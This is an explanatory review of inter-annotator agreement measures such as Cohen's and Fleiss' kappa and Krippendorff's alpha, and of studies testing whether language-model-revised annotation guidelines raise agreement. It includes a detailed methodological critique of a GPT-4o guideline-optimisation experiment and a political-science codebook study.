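# Language-model guidance for human annotators and its effect on inter-annotator agreement

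## What is inter-annotator agreement, and how can guidance change it?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people give the same labels to the same texts. These people are called annotators, though social scientists call them coders and evaluators call them raters. They may mark a comment as toxic or harmless, sort a web page by topic, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. They usually work from guidelines, which are written rules for when each label applies. Some projects now also show them guidance from a language model, which here means anything the model produces that annotators see while they label.

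Researchers train classifiers on labelled examples, then score them by comparing their output with reference labels, the labels treated as correct. Chatbot developers also ask annotators to compare pairs of answers. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Wrong labels therefore damage both training and testing. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of the share of wrong labels in well-known datasets. The estimates are 6.1% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in news text), 23.9% for TACRED (relations between entities such as people and organisations) and up to 30% for GoEmotions (emotions in online comments).

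The main reason to have several people label the same text is to find out whether they choose the same label. The extra labels also allow a majority vote. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a team can calculate agreement without knowing the right answers, which largely explains its popularity. Agreement shows that a labelling process is repeatable, but annotators can agree on a wrong label.

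### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which two annotators chose the same label. Its weakness is that two people who label at random also agree some of the time, and with only two labels to choose from they agree often. Chance-corrected coefficients take that part out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most by which it could have exceeded chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

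Cohen's kappa applies this formula to two annotators and works out $p_e$ from how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators label 100 texts "yes" or "no", and each says yes to half of them. By chance they would both say yes on 25 texts and both say no on 25, so $p_e$ is 0.50. If they in fact agree on 90 texts, kappa is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80. With the same 90% agreement but a different mix of labels, the result looks nothing like that:

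| | Balanced labels | Skewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say yes | 45 | 88 |
| Both annotators say no | 45 | 2 |
| Only annotator A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only annotator B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the skewed case, each annotator says yes to 93 of the 100 texts. Chance agreement is then 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87, so agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.13. The annotators' actual agreement is 0.03 above chance.

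Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several annotators. For each text, it uses the share of annotator pairs that agree. If four out of five people say yes, six of the ten pairs agree, so the share is 0.6. The average of these shares is the observed agreement, and the chance term comes from the pooled proportions of each label. Klie and colleagues point out that the coefficient strictly assumes a new random sample of annotators for every text, but teams also use it when the same people label everything.

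Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, $1 - D_o/D_e$, which is the same formula rearranged. Its practical advantages are that it allows missing labels and can weight disagreements on an ordered scale, so that a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in their standard survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, thought weighted, alpha-like measures were a better fit for many annotation tasks, but warned that their values are even harder to interpret. Skewed labels affect alpha too, and its values for the two columns above are 0.80 and 0.24.

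High agreement with a low kappa occurs regularly in real projects. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a rating dimension with 78.6% exact agreement, no two scores more than one point apart, and a kappa of −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), on social media commentary about AI harms, kappa fell to exactly 0.000 on some subsets despite high observed agreement, because one annotator had chosen the dominant label every time. If annotator A always says yes, the observed agreement is the share of texts to which B says yes. The chance agreement is the same share, so the numerator of kappa is zero.

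Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative coefficient, AC1, whose chance term shrinks as labels become more lopsided; it gives 0.89 on the skewed column. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports Gwet's objection that kappa's chance term treats every rating as though the annotator had assigned it at random. It also cites the opposing view of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve when nearly all the items are alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) adds that the chance term is derived from a model of how annotators would assign labels, rather than observed. It cites one view that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than correcting a defect.

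The worked example gives Kraemer's side some support. At least one annotator said no to twelve of the skewed texts, but both said no to only two of them. For a project that exists to find the rare "no" texts, 0.23 is a fair warning, because 90% overstates how well the annotators agree on those texts.

If new guidelines lead annotators to use a rare label more often, kappa can rise even though they agree on no more texts than before. Comparing agreement with and without guidance is safest when both conditions use the same texts and the researchers report percentage agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient such as kappa, and the share of each label.

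### Why annotators disagree

An agreement coefficient does not show why two annotators differed. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) groups the causes into factors of the data, the task and the annotator, while Harvey and colleagues separate error, ambiguous instructions, uninformative data, subjectivity and annotators from the wrong population. The following five causes are the useful ones for judging what guidance can do. The Berlin and slur examples come from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026).

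| Source of disagreement | Example | What guidelines can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | In "Berlin decided ...", is Berlin a place or an organisation? | Settle the matter with one added sentence |
| Unclear text | A post contains a reclaimed slur and nothing shows who wrote it | Set a default or an "unclear" label; the context is still missing |
| Missing knowledge | An annotator does not know the slang on a drug-market page | Supply definitions and background, as far as people will read them |
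| Inattention | A tired annotator skims and goes by keywords | Very little; the remedies are feedback, retraining and screening |
| Real difference of view | One annotator likes detailed answers, another likes short ones | Prescribe one view, which the other annotator then applies without holding it |

Guidelines can fully address only the disagreement caused by an unclear rule, and even then they don't always raise agreement. Chiang and Lee (2022) ran a controlled test of different instructions in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. Crowd workers, people hired online for short tasks, saw a text with its correct answer and marked the words that supported the answer. Three screened workers annotated each text, with 100 texts from each of two datasets. Some instructions were vague ("if you think it to support" the answer). One gave an operational rule, which was to mark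 a word if removing it would lower the worker's confidence in the answer. On film reviews, the operational rule produced the highest agreement of all the instructions, while adding worked examples to a vague instruction did not help. On a set of common-sense questions, most of these effects disappeared, perhaps, as Chiang and Lee suggest, because the questions were short and the workers already agreed well.

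Inattention can be common among annotators. In the same study, workers with an approval rate above 80% marked no words in about 17% of their submissions on the common-sense questions, although the instructions warned that such submissions would be rejected. Among workers with approval above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. Even conscientious annotators are sometimes inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of this inconsistency must come from carelessness and some from ambiguous texts. Asking the same person twice would help to distinguish the two, but hardly any studies do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive.

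In the preference data used to train chatbots, annotators disagree mostly because their views differ. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, with weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the causes, often several for one pair. Answer length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers, such as invented facts, were a cause in 14% and 24%, and underspecified requests, a case of unclear text, in 20% and 22%.

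Annotators sometimes give different answers that are both correct. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, annotators reviewed the cases where their answers differed and could mark a difference as "orthogonal" if both answers were correct. They had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. When orthogonal cases and corrected errors were counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

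Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated every low-agreement label as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the widespread disagreement was more likely due to unclear instructions or unclear data. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a remedy for both ambiguity and subjectivity. A firm rule does produce matching labels, but some tasks are meant to show how people differ, and for those tasks the rule would remove the differences from the labels.

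### Labelling, measuring and revising

Teams had a standard way to improve annotation guidelines long before language models could write them. Several annotators label the same small batch of texts, the team measures agreement and examines the disagreements, someone revises the guidelines, and the annotators label a new batch. *What About Emotions?* (2025), a project on emotions in app reviews, used this procedure. After each batch, the team computed Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators to see who disagreed with whom. It also made confusion matrices, tables showing which labels two annotators chose when they disagreed, then met to discuss the recurring mix-ups. The team set a minimum kappa of 0.60. It tried to change the guidelines as little as possible at that stage because each change could make earlier labels inconsistent with later ones.

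Other teams stop at different levels of agreement. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a minimum of 0.8 and reports that two rounds are usually enough. Krippendorff treated an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and later preferred 0.9. On a widely used scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". Klie and colleagues consider all such thresholds arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, which seems right given how much the mix of labels alone can change kappa.

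*Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (Jin, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest record of agreement rising as guidelines are revised. It describes CoDA, a corpus of 10,000 pages from the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software such as Tor. Ten annotators from a company that analyses cyber threats sorted the pages into ten topics, such as drugs, hacking and gambling. They trained in three rounds, each with 50 new documents. In each round, all ten labelled the same documents, discussed their disagreements and gave feedback, and the team revised the guidelines. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 in the first round to 0.72 in the second and 0.88 in the third.

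Kappa rose by 0.21 without a language model, but the study does not show what caused the rise. The guidelines improved, but the annotators also practised and talked to one another, and discussion can lead a group to adopt shared habits that nobody writes down. Each round used different documents, so the last batch may have been easier or had a different mix of topics. No comparison group kept the original guidelines. After training, each remaining document went to a single annotator, so the 0.88 measures agreement on only 50 training documents, and agreement on the thousands that followed is uncertain.

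The part played by the team can be substantial. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators reached exact agreement of 0.62 on whether a text contained stigma. In the next round a newcomer joined two of them, and agreement fell to 0.39. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, the returning annotators in 30.0% and 24.7%. If the written guidelines had carried everything the experienced annotators had learned, a new reader should not have landed so far from them. (One newcomer is a thin basis, of course, and may have been unusual.)

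Agreement also rose after a second labelling round in *A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025), by 0.37 overall and by 0.35 in Fleiss' kappa. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot texts to find and fix gaps in its guidelines and then had five people label each text, but disagreements persisted. The paper attributes them to real boundary cases, citing the fact that all five annotators chose different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because an unclear rule typically splits people between two labels rather than five.

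A team can also raise agreement by changing the task. It may merge two categories that annotators confuse, or drop awkward texts, as the dark-web team did with pages that covered more than one topic. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had worked on gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where constant interruptions made it hard to code sentence by sentence. The researcher's team switched to longer stretches of text because this improved agreement, but it could then no longer count how often a stereotype came up, and repetition may matter to a listener.

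Guidance from a language model has to be compared with this loop rather than with unrevised guidelines. If a team has a model rewrite its rules and kappa rises by 0.2, the gain matches what ten people achieved in Jin and colleagues' month-long training phase. The model may still be worth using because it could save time. To show that the model itself caused the gain, an experiment would need to randomly assign annotators who are new to the task to model-revised or human-revised guidelines and give both groups the same texts.

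Published work rarely gives enough detail for even an informal comparison. Of the dataset papers with manual annotation that Klie and colleagues examined, 22% reported working in repeated cycles and 10% reported refining the labels or guidelines. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers made the guidelines available for 34.1% of the tasks and mentioned annotator training for 18.7%.

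### Four kinds of guidance

Language models can guide annotators in four ways. A model can write or revise the guidelines so that annotators have clearer rules before they start. It can supply criteria, which are specific questions that annotators answer about a text before they judge it overall. It can suggest a label that annotators see before deciding and can accept or change. It can also provide explanations that give reasons for a label, or critiques that point out faults in the text.

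These kinds of guidance act on different sources of disagreement. Rewritten guidelines address unclear rules and, if they include background, missing knowledge. Criteria also clarify the rule, by splitting one vague question into several narrower ones, and they may prevent some inattention because the annotator has to look at each point. An explanation can supply a fact the annotator lacked, but it can also mislead them. A suggested label can raise agreement without addressing any of the five sources, because two annotators who both accept the model's answer will match even if the rule is still unclear and neither has read the text closely. Their judgements are then no longer independent, although the usual interpretation of kappa assumes they are.

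## Can a language model rewrite guidelines so that annotators agree more?

In *Automating Annotation Guideline Improvements using LLMs*, Bibal, Gerlek and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators agreed more after GPT-4o rewrote the guidelines. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, barely changed across all 39 names in the test, rising from 0.488 to 0.499. On 11 of those names, it rose from 0.593 to 0.84. Whether the study supports this larger gain depends on how the researchers chose the 11 names.

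The task was named-entity recognition, which means finding the names in a text and labeling the type of thing each one refers to. The guidelines and sentences came from WNUT-17, a dataset of tweets and other online comments built around rare and newly coined names. *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset and gives "so.. kktny in 30 mins?!" as an example of its difficulty, since even experts have trouble working out what "kktny" is. Annotators choose among six entity types: person, location, corporation, product, creative work and group. The original guidelines give each type only a few short sentences.

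### The workflow, with people and with models

Bibal and colleagues started from a workflow for crowd workers with four steps: annotate, justify, reconsider and fix. Workers label the sentences, give reasons for their labels, and then reconsider the labels in light of those reasons. In the last step the researchers, not the workers, revise the guidelines to settle the disagreements, and the labelling starts again.

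*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reviews an earlier method that resembles the justify and reconsider steps. Each worker read another worker's argument for the opposite answer, then confirmed or changed their own answer. This generally raised accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further.

Researchers had been using crowds to repair texts and instructions for years. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) introduced Find-Fix-Verify, a pattern for editing documents in which one set of workers marks passages that need attention, a second rewrites them and a third votes on the rewrites. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) applied a similar division of labour to task instructions. Workers flagged questions with more than one defensible answer and proposed a rule for each, and the person running the task decided what to adopt.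 According to *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022), TaskMate had workers expand minimal instructions into detailed ones, which took more time and money. Few of these projects show how better instructions affect the labels. Bragg and colleagues had two experts rate the instructions, because every participant had a different idea of the correct answers. Pradhan and colleagues did measure accuracy against expert labels, on six image-labelling tasks, and found that it improved when they added ambiguous examples that workers had found.

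In the automated version, ten copies of GPT-4o replace the workers. Each of these annotator models receives the guidelines and a sentence, and returns a label for every word and punctuation mark along with its reasoning, so annotating and justifying are one step. Bibal and colleagues dropped the reconsider step because the labels were mostly the same before and after it. Another call to GPT-4o, the optimizer, then rewrites the guidelines, and the annotator models label the sentences again. The guidelines used in the human test came from four rounds of this process.

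The optimizer's prompt contains four pieces of information:

- the current guidelines;
- the current inter-annotator agreement;
- examples of the words on which the annotator models disagreed;
- the sentences used for annotation.

The prompt also restricts the optimizer to changing the descriptions of the six types, and requires it to invent any examples instead of taking them from the dataset. The optimizer's goal is to reduce disagreement, and in particular to avoid new disagreements on the listed sentences. The prompt includes no reference labels and doesn't explain what the dataset is for, so a rule that is clear but wrong for the project would meet this goal as well as a correct one.

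### What the optimizer changed

The original entry for "location" was circular, defining locations as "Names that are locations (e.g. France)". After one round it read "Names that are specific geographic locations or landmarks", with the Eiffel Tower as an added example. Both versions excluded locations without their own name, but the new one did so more concretely, by ruling out generic words such as "park" or "river" when no specific name goes with them.

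The optimizer also removed a mistake from the entry for "corporation". The original entry warns annotators not to mark *locations* without their own name, a sentence that seems to have been copied from the entry above. GPT-4o replaced it with a warning about generic words such as "store" and "company". The version based on the crowd's work kept the mistake.

The change to "product" is less welcome. Derczynski and colleagues define products in one place as tangible goods or well-defined services, but their detailed entry requires a product to be something you can touch. The optimizer resolved this conflict by excluding services. Yet Derczynski and colleagues treat "Amazon Web Services" as the name of a product. If every annotator followed the new rule, they would all leave it unmarked, agreeing perfectly on an answer that the dataset's creators consider wrong.

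By the fourth round, the guidelines also told annotators not to mark days of the week as locations or verbs as products. A person is unlikely to label "Tuesday" as a place, so these rules probably correct mistakes that GPT-4o made when it had to label every word separately. For human readers, they mostly add length.

Twitter handles, by contrast, were a problem for people but not for the models. The original guidelines have no rule for whether a handle such as @JohnDoe counts as a person's name when it opens a tweet to show whom the tweet is addressing. Derczynski and colleagues left this out deliberately, since an account can stand for a person, an organisation, a region or a building. People struggled with handles in all the experiments, and the revision based on the first crowd round added rules on handles for persons, locations, corporations and groups.

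The optimizer's first revision did not mention handles, and a rule on them appeared only in the second round. Under the original guidelines, the annotator models generally left handles unmarked, typically on the grounds that a username fits none of the six types, so there was little disagreement to resolve. Ten copies of one model tend to interpret a text the same way, so their agreement is poor evidence that a rule is clear to people. The automated workflow finds the points on which GPT-4o is inconsistent, which only partly overlap with those on which people disagree.

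The final rule on handles also reversed the models' initial interpretation. Annotators should now mark a handle if it clearly refers to a person or a group. Unlike the crowd-based version, the rule does not cover the handles of companies or places. Each annotator must still decide whether a handle such as @KaulitzClub clearly refers to a person or a group.

### Time and cost

A crowd worker took about 1 hour 52 minutes to complete the workflow once and relabel the sentences, based on the median time for each step. GPT-4o took 18.43 seconds. At $8 an hour, the minimum rate on the recruitment platform Prolific, the worker's time costs about $15, while the model's calls cost $0.02. Bibal and colleagues conclude that the models were more than 300 times faster and more than 700 times cheaper, which matches these figures.

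The cost comparison is not like for like, because the worker's $15 pays for 20 sentences and the model's $0.02 pays for one. For 20 sentences and ten annotators, the models cost about $4 and the workers would cost about $150, so the models were roughly 37 times cheaper. (Even the $4 is a little high, since the calculation counts the optimizer's single call 200 times.)

The gap in elapsed time was far wider than 300 to one. The crowd version took about a week and a half, partly because the manager had to wait for the workers from the first step to become available again. Many workers also had technical problems, and a significant number cheated, left the task unfinished or labelled almost at random. Bibal and colleagues did not measure the manager's time or the time needed to program the automated version. All these savings come from revising the guidelines, and people still have to read the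 revised guidelines and label the data.

### The test with human annotators

Eight staff members labelled 20 sentences containing 39 entities, using both the original guidelines and the version from the fourth round. Bibal and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa for all the entities and then for four smaller selections:

| Entities included | Number | Original guidelines | Rewritten guidelines | Change |
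|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.488 | 0.499 | +0.011 |
| Without intrinsically unclear entities | 25 | 0.558 | 0.613 | +0.055 |
| Without entities where an annotator lacked knowledge | 26 | 0.441 | 0.474 | +0.033 |
| Without entities affected by inattention | 34 | 0.463 | 0.478 | +0.015 |
| Without any of the three | 11 | 0.593 | 0.840 | +0.247 |

For a project that has to label every name in its texts, the relevant result is the one for all 39 entities, where the gain of 0.011 is too small to matter. The paper's abstract gives only the figures for the 11 remaining entities and does not mention the exclusions.

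The researchers judged an entity intrinsically unclear if its context did not help annotators decide. One example comes from a mostly Indonesian sales message about a jacket, full of abbreviations and contact numbers. To find gaps in annotators' knowledge, the researchers looked for labels that seemed odd and that an internet search could easily have corrected, then interviewed the annotators. In a joke about a football manager known as Big Sam, "Real" means the club Real Madrid, but one annotator took it for a singer whom Big Sam managed. The interviews also revealed cases of inattention, in which an annotator had missed an entity or forgotten an instruction.

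Clearer rules do little to help when the text is unclear or when annotators lack knowledge or aren't paying attention, so it is reasonable to look separately at entities where the rule was the main difficulty. However, the way the researchers selected those entities is a problem, and so is the small number left.

### Can 11 entities support the claim?

Bibal and colleagues chose which entities to exclude after they had seen the labels. They removed the same entities from both conditions, so the exclusions do not automatically favour the rewritten guidelines, but the choice could still be biased. If annotators agreed on an entity under the original guidelines and disagreed under the new ones, a researcher who expects the new guidelines to work better has a reason to look for a lapse of attention or a gap in knowledge. With eight people to interview, there is a fair chance of finding one, and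 a single annotator's gap in knowledge was enough to remove an entity. The researchers describe no precaution such as having someone tag the entities without knowing which guidelines had produced the disagreement.

The published figures allow a rough check on what happened to the excluded entities. If chance agreement was about the same in every group, the change in kappa for all 39 entities is the weighted average of the change for the 11 that stayed in and the change $x$ for the 28 that dropped out:

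$$39 \times 0.011 = 11 \times 0.247 + 28x$$

This gives an $x$ of about −0.08. In other words, agreement on the excluded entities seems to have *fallen* under the rewritten guidelines. If unclear texts and missing knowledge had merely hidden the benefit of better rules, agreement on those entities should have stayed about the same. The fall may be due to chance, but if chance can shift the result for 28 entities by 0.08, it can shift the result for 11 by more. The new guidelines may also have made hard cases harder, or the exclusions may have happened to catch the entities on which they did badly. (The calculation is only approximate, because chance agreement probably differed somewhat between the groups.)

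Another problem is that the staff members apparently labelled the same sentences that the optimizer used to revise the rules. Bibal and colleagues describe only one set of 20 sentences, and the optimizer's prompt includes the sentences for annotation, with an instruction to prevent new disagreements on them. The ban on copying examples from the dataset helps a little, but a rule can be tailored to a sentence without quoting it. Agreement may be lower on new sentences, which are what a real project has to label.

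The same eight staff members also used both versions of the guidelines, so differences between people cannot explain the gap. However, they had practice by the second round and may have remembered the first. The paper does not state which version they used first. If it was the original, some of the improvement could come from seeing the sentences again. Having half the group start with each version would have balanced the effect of practice.

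Finally, the reported margins of error are too small. Bibal and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.836 to 0.845 for the kappa of 0.84. If all eight annotators gave an entity the same label and one of them then changed it, seven of the 28 pairs of annotators would disagree about that entity. Kappa for the 11 entities would drop by about 0.03, which is three times the width of the interval.

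The researchers calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and calculated kappa for each. The spread of those values indicates how uncertain kappa is. Their average is very precise with that many samples, and more samples would make it more precise even though there are still only 11 entities. The printed intervals are narrow enough that they look like intervals for this average, though the paper doesn't say how the researchers computed them from the samples.

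If the inference is right, the intervals for kappa itself are about 32 times as wide (the square root of 1,000). Kappa is then 0.84 ± 0.14 for the rewritten guidelines and 0.593 ± 0.17 for the original ones, so the two ranges overlap. The overlap does not rule out an improvement, especially as the same people labelled the same entities both times. It would be better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two kappas, but that requires the individual labels. For all 39 entities, the corrected margins are about ± 0.1, roughly nine times the observed gain.

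### What would test the explanation

Bibal and colleagues interpret the small overall gain as a sign that other sources of disagreement can hide the benefit of better guidelines, and they advise teams to address those sources at the same time. This is plausible, since a sharper definition of "group" will not help an annotator who has never heard of Real Madrid. A team that fixed only the definition could wrongly conclude that guidelines make no difference. But the study cannot distinguish this explanation from a lucky or biased selection of entities.

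A new experiment could test whether Bibal and colleagues are right. Before labeling begins, independent judges who don't know how the guidelines differ would mark the unclear entities. New annotators would then label sentences that the optimizer had never processed, with a random half using the original guidelines and the other half the rewritten ones. All annotators would receive the same short notes on obscure names, so that no data has to be discarded for lack of knowledge. If Bibal and colleagues are right, the rewritten guidelines should noticeably raise agreement on the clear entities and leave it about level on the rest.

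The experiment would also need more entities. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of clear entities, reducing it from ± 0.14 to ± 0.05 would take nearly 90 of them. That would mean labelling about 300 entities, since only 11 of 39 remained after the exclusions in the original test. Bibal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and one task, but they do not discuss the number of entities. A newer model than GPT-4o might well write better rules, but repeating this test would leave the same doubts about them.

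It would also help to ask annotators which rule they applied to each entity. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that two annotators can choose the same label using different definitions in the guidelines, in which case their agreement does not show that the guidelines worked as intended. If the rewritten guidelines caused the gain in agreement, annotators should be citing the rewritten passages for the entities they newly agree on.

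WNUT-17 also comes with reference labels, so researchers could check whether the rewritten guidelines make annotators' labels match them more closely. Handles would have to be left out or scored separately because the dataset's creators never settled on a rule for them. Products would need particular attention because the optimizer's rule excluding services conflicts with the original definition.

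## Do clearer guidelines raise agreement in other studies, and is the model the cause?

Bibal and colleagues' overall gain was too small to show whether clearer guidelines help at all. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), a political science paper, provides stronger evidence. It reports that Krippendorff's alpha among three annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 after the guidelines were revised. A language model had helped draft the original guidelines, but a person wrote the revision.

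### Fourteen tasks with guidelines drafted by GPT-5.5

The researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. Most of the studies had not published their guidelines, which social scientists call codebooks, so the researchers reconstructed them. They uploaded each article to GPT-5.5 and asked for a definition and separate rules for "yes", "no" and borderline cases, each at most ten words long, along with keywords and short summaries of the article and its data. They checked every part against the article and corrected it where necessary.

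The three annotators were the authors themselves, all doctoral students with training in political science. They labelled 100 texts for each task without practising together or discussing difficult cases, because they wanted people and models to work from the same written information. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts. Agreement among the three people ranged from near-perfect to chance level, as these six tasks illustrate:

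| Topic to identify | Krippendorff's alpha | Average pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.869 | 98.7% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.734 | 88.0% |
| Gun control | 0.411 | 72.0% |
| Commercial issues | 0.372 | 90.0% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.266 | 64.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.022 | 53.3% |

Annotators agreed about equally often on fiscal policy and commercial issues, but alpha is half as high for commercial issues because few of those texts received a "yes".

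The models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with each other. On the seven tasks with the highest agreement among people, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts and unclear rules, which affect any annotator.

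Some of the unclear rules probably come from the prompt, which had GPT-5.5 list borderline cases but didn't require it to say how to label them. For speeches that treat climate change as a security threat, the borderline entry is "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction", and it has no label. One of the texts the annotators disagreed on was a speech about global warming threatening the survival of a small island state. For emotive rhetoric in parliament, the guidelines don't specify whether routine thanks and praise count. One more sentence could have resolved either question, so the ten-word limit may have contributed as much to the unclear rules as the model did.

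The study has no human-drafted guidelines for the same 14 tasks, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.5's drafts were better or worse than a person's. It also included texts from two other projects, labeled using the original researchers' own guidelines, with average alphas of 0.51 and 0.55. The average for the 14 tasks with GPT-5.5's drafts was lower, at 0.45, but the tasks were different, so the gap may have nothing to do with who wrote the guidelines.

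### One revision and two tests

The researchers chose a task for the revision that used advice given to US leaders during Cold War crises. Annotators had to decide whether a text dealt mainly with the adversary's domestic politics and will to fight, or with military matters. The task had the third-lowest alpha of the 14, which left plenty of room for improvement.

According to the appendix, one of the authors wrote the more detailed version, with no mention of help from a model. The main text describes the changes as clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. In the appendix, however, the two versions have the same definition and almost identical rules. The main addition is four example passages, two military and two political. The appendix may not show the original version that annotators used, because the rules it shows are far longer than the ten-word rules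 for the other tasks, so it is unclear whether sharper rules or added examples raised agreement. If the examples did, the result differs from Chiang and Lee's, whose crowd workers did not benefit from examples added to a vague instruction.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the revision on themselves and on crowd workers:

| Comparison | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three authors, 100 texts | about 0.27 | about 0.64 |
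| Alpha among crowd workers, 20 texts | 0.047 | 0.355 |
| Workers' agreement with the authors' labels, 20 texts | 60.3% | 65.8% |

The authors' own result is hard to interpret. They labelled the same 100 texts both times, one of them had written the new guidelines, and they expected agreement to rise. Nobody relabelled the texts with the original guidelines, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from reading the texts a second time.

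With the revised guidelines, the authors disagreed with the labels from the original Cold War study about as often as they disagreed with one another. This suggests that they did more than adopt each other's habits, because doing only that should have made them agree more with one another than with the original labels.

After the revision, several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the authors, but two small ones, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to apply longer and more complex instructions consistently.

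The experiment with crowd workers is the cleaner test. The researchers recruited 165 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of the 14 tasks or to the revised version of the Cold War task. Each person labelled 20 texts, half from those on which the models had agreed most and half from those on which they had agreed least. Ten people used the original Cold War guidelines and 12 used the revised ones. They saw the texts only once, so memory of an earlier round cannot explain the difference between the groups. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

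They measured disagreement on each text with Gini impurity:

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who answered "yes". Gini impurity is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided. It is also the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, will differ. Average Gini impurity fell from 0.418 with the original guidelines to 0.288 with the revised ones.

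Adjusted for group size, these figures mean that two workers agreed on about 54% of the texts with the original guidelines and about 69% with the revised ones. The published alphas imply chance agreement of about 51% in both groups, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the gain.

The result is still based on 22 people and one task. The statistical test (p = 0.005) treats the 20 texts as independent, but the same few workers labelled all of them, so one careless worker could lower agreement on every text. Carelessness would have to be very common to produce the whole gap, however. If attentive workers agreed 69% of the time, about five of the ten people in the original group would have to answer at random to bring agreement down to 54%.

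The revised guidelines made workers more consistent with one another, but did not clearly bring them closer to the authors' labels, which reflect the interpretation the authors had in mind. Agreement with those labels rose by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to +17, so the data are compatible with no improvement.

### Finding unclear rules by comparing models

Nakamura and colleagues also propose using disagreement among models to find the texts that people should discuss when they revise guidelines. They calculated Gini impurity again, this time with $p$ as the share of the 13 models that answered "yes", and compared texts on which the three authors had agreed with texts on which they had split:

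| Tasks | Models' Gini when people agreed | Models' Gini when people split |
|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement (alpha above 0.4) | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower human agreement (alpha below 0.4) | 0.085 | 0.239 |

For comparison, the value is 0.14 if one of the 13 models disagrees with the rest, and 0.26 if two do. On texts that the authors disagreed about, the models therefore disagreed on average nearly as much as in an 11–2 vote.

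For two of the tasks, five political scientists with relevant expertise each labelled 20 texts. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but 60% on those where the models agreed least.

In the proposed procedure, people first label a small random sample and fix the obvious gaps in the guidelines. Several models then label more texts, and people review the ones on which the models differ. The team revises the guidelines until clearer wording no longer resolves the disagreements. (For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues calculate a range of possible results instead of forcing a label.)

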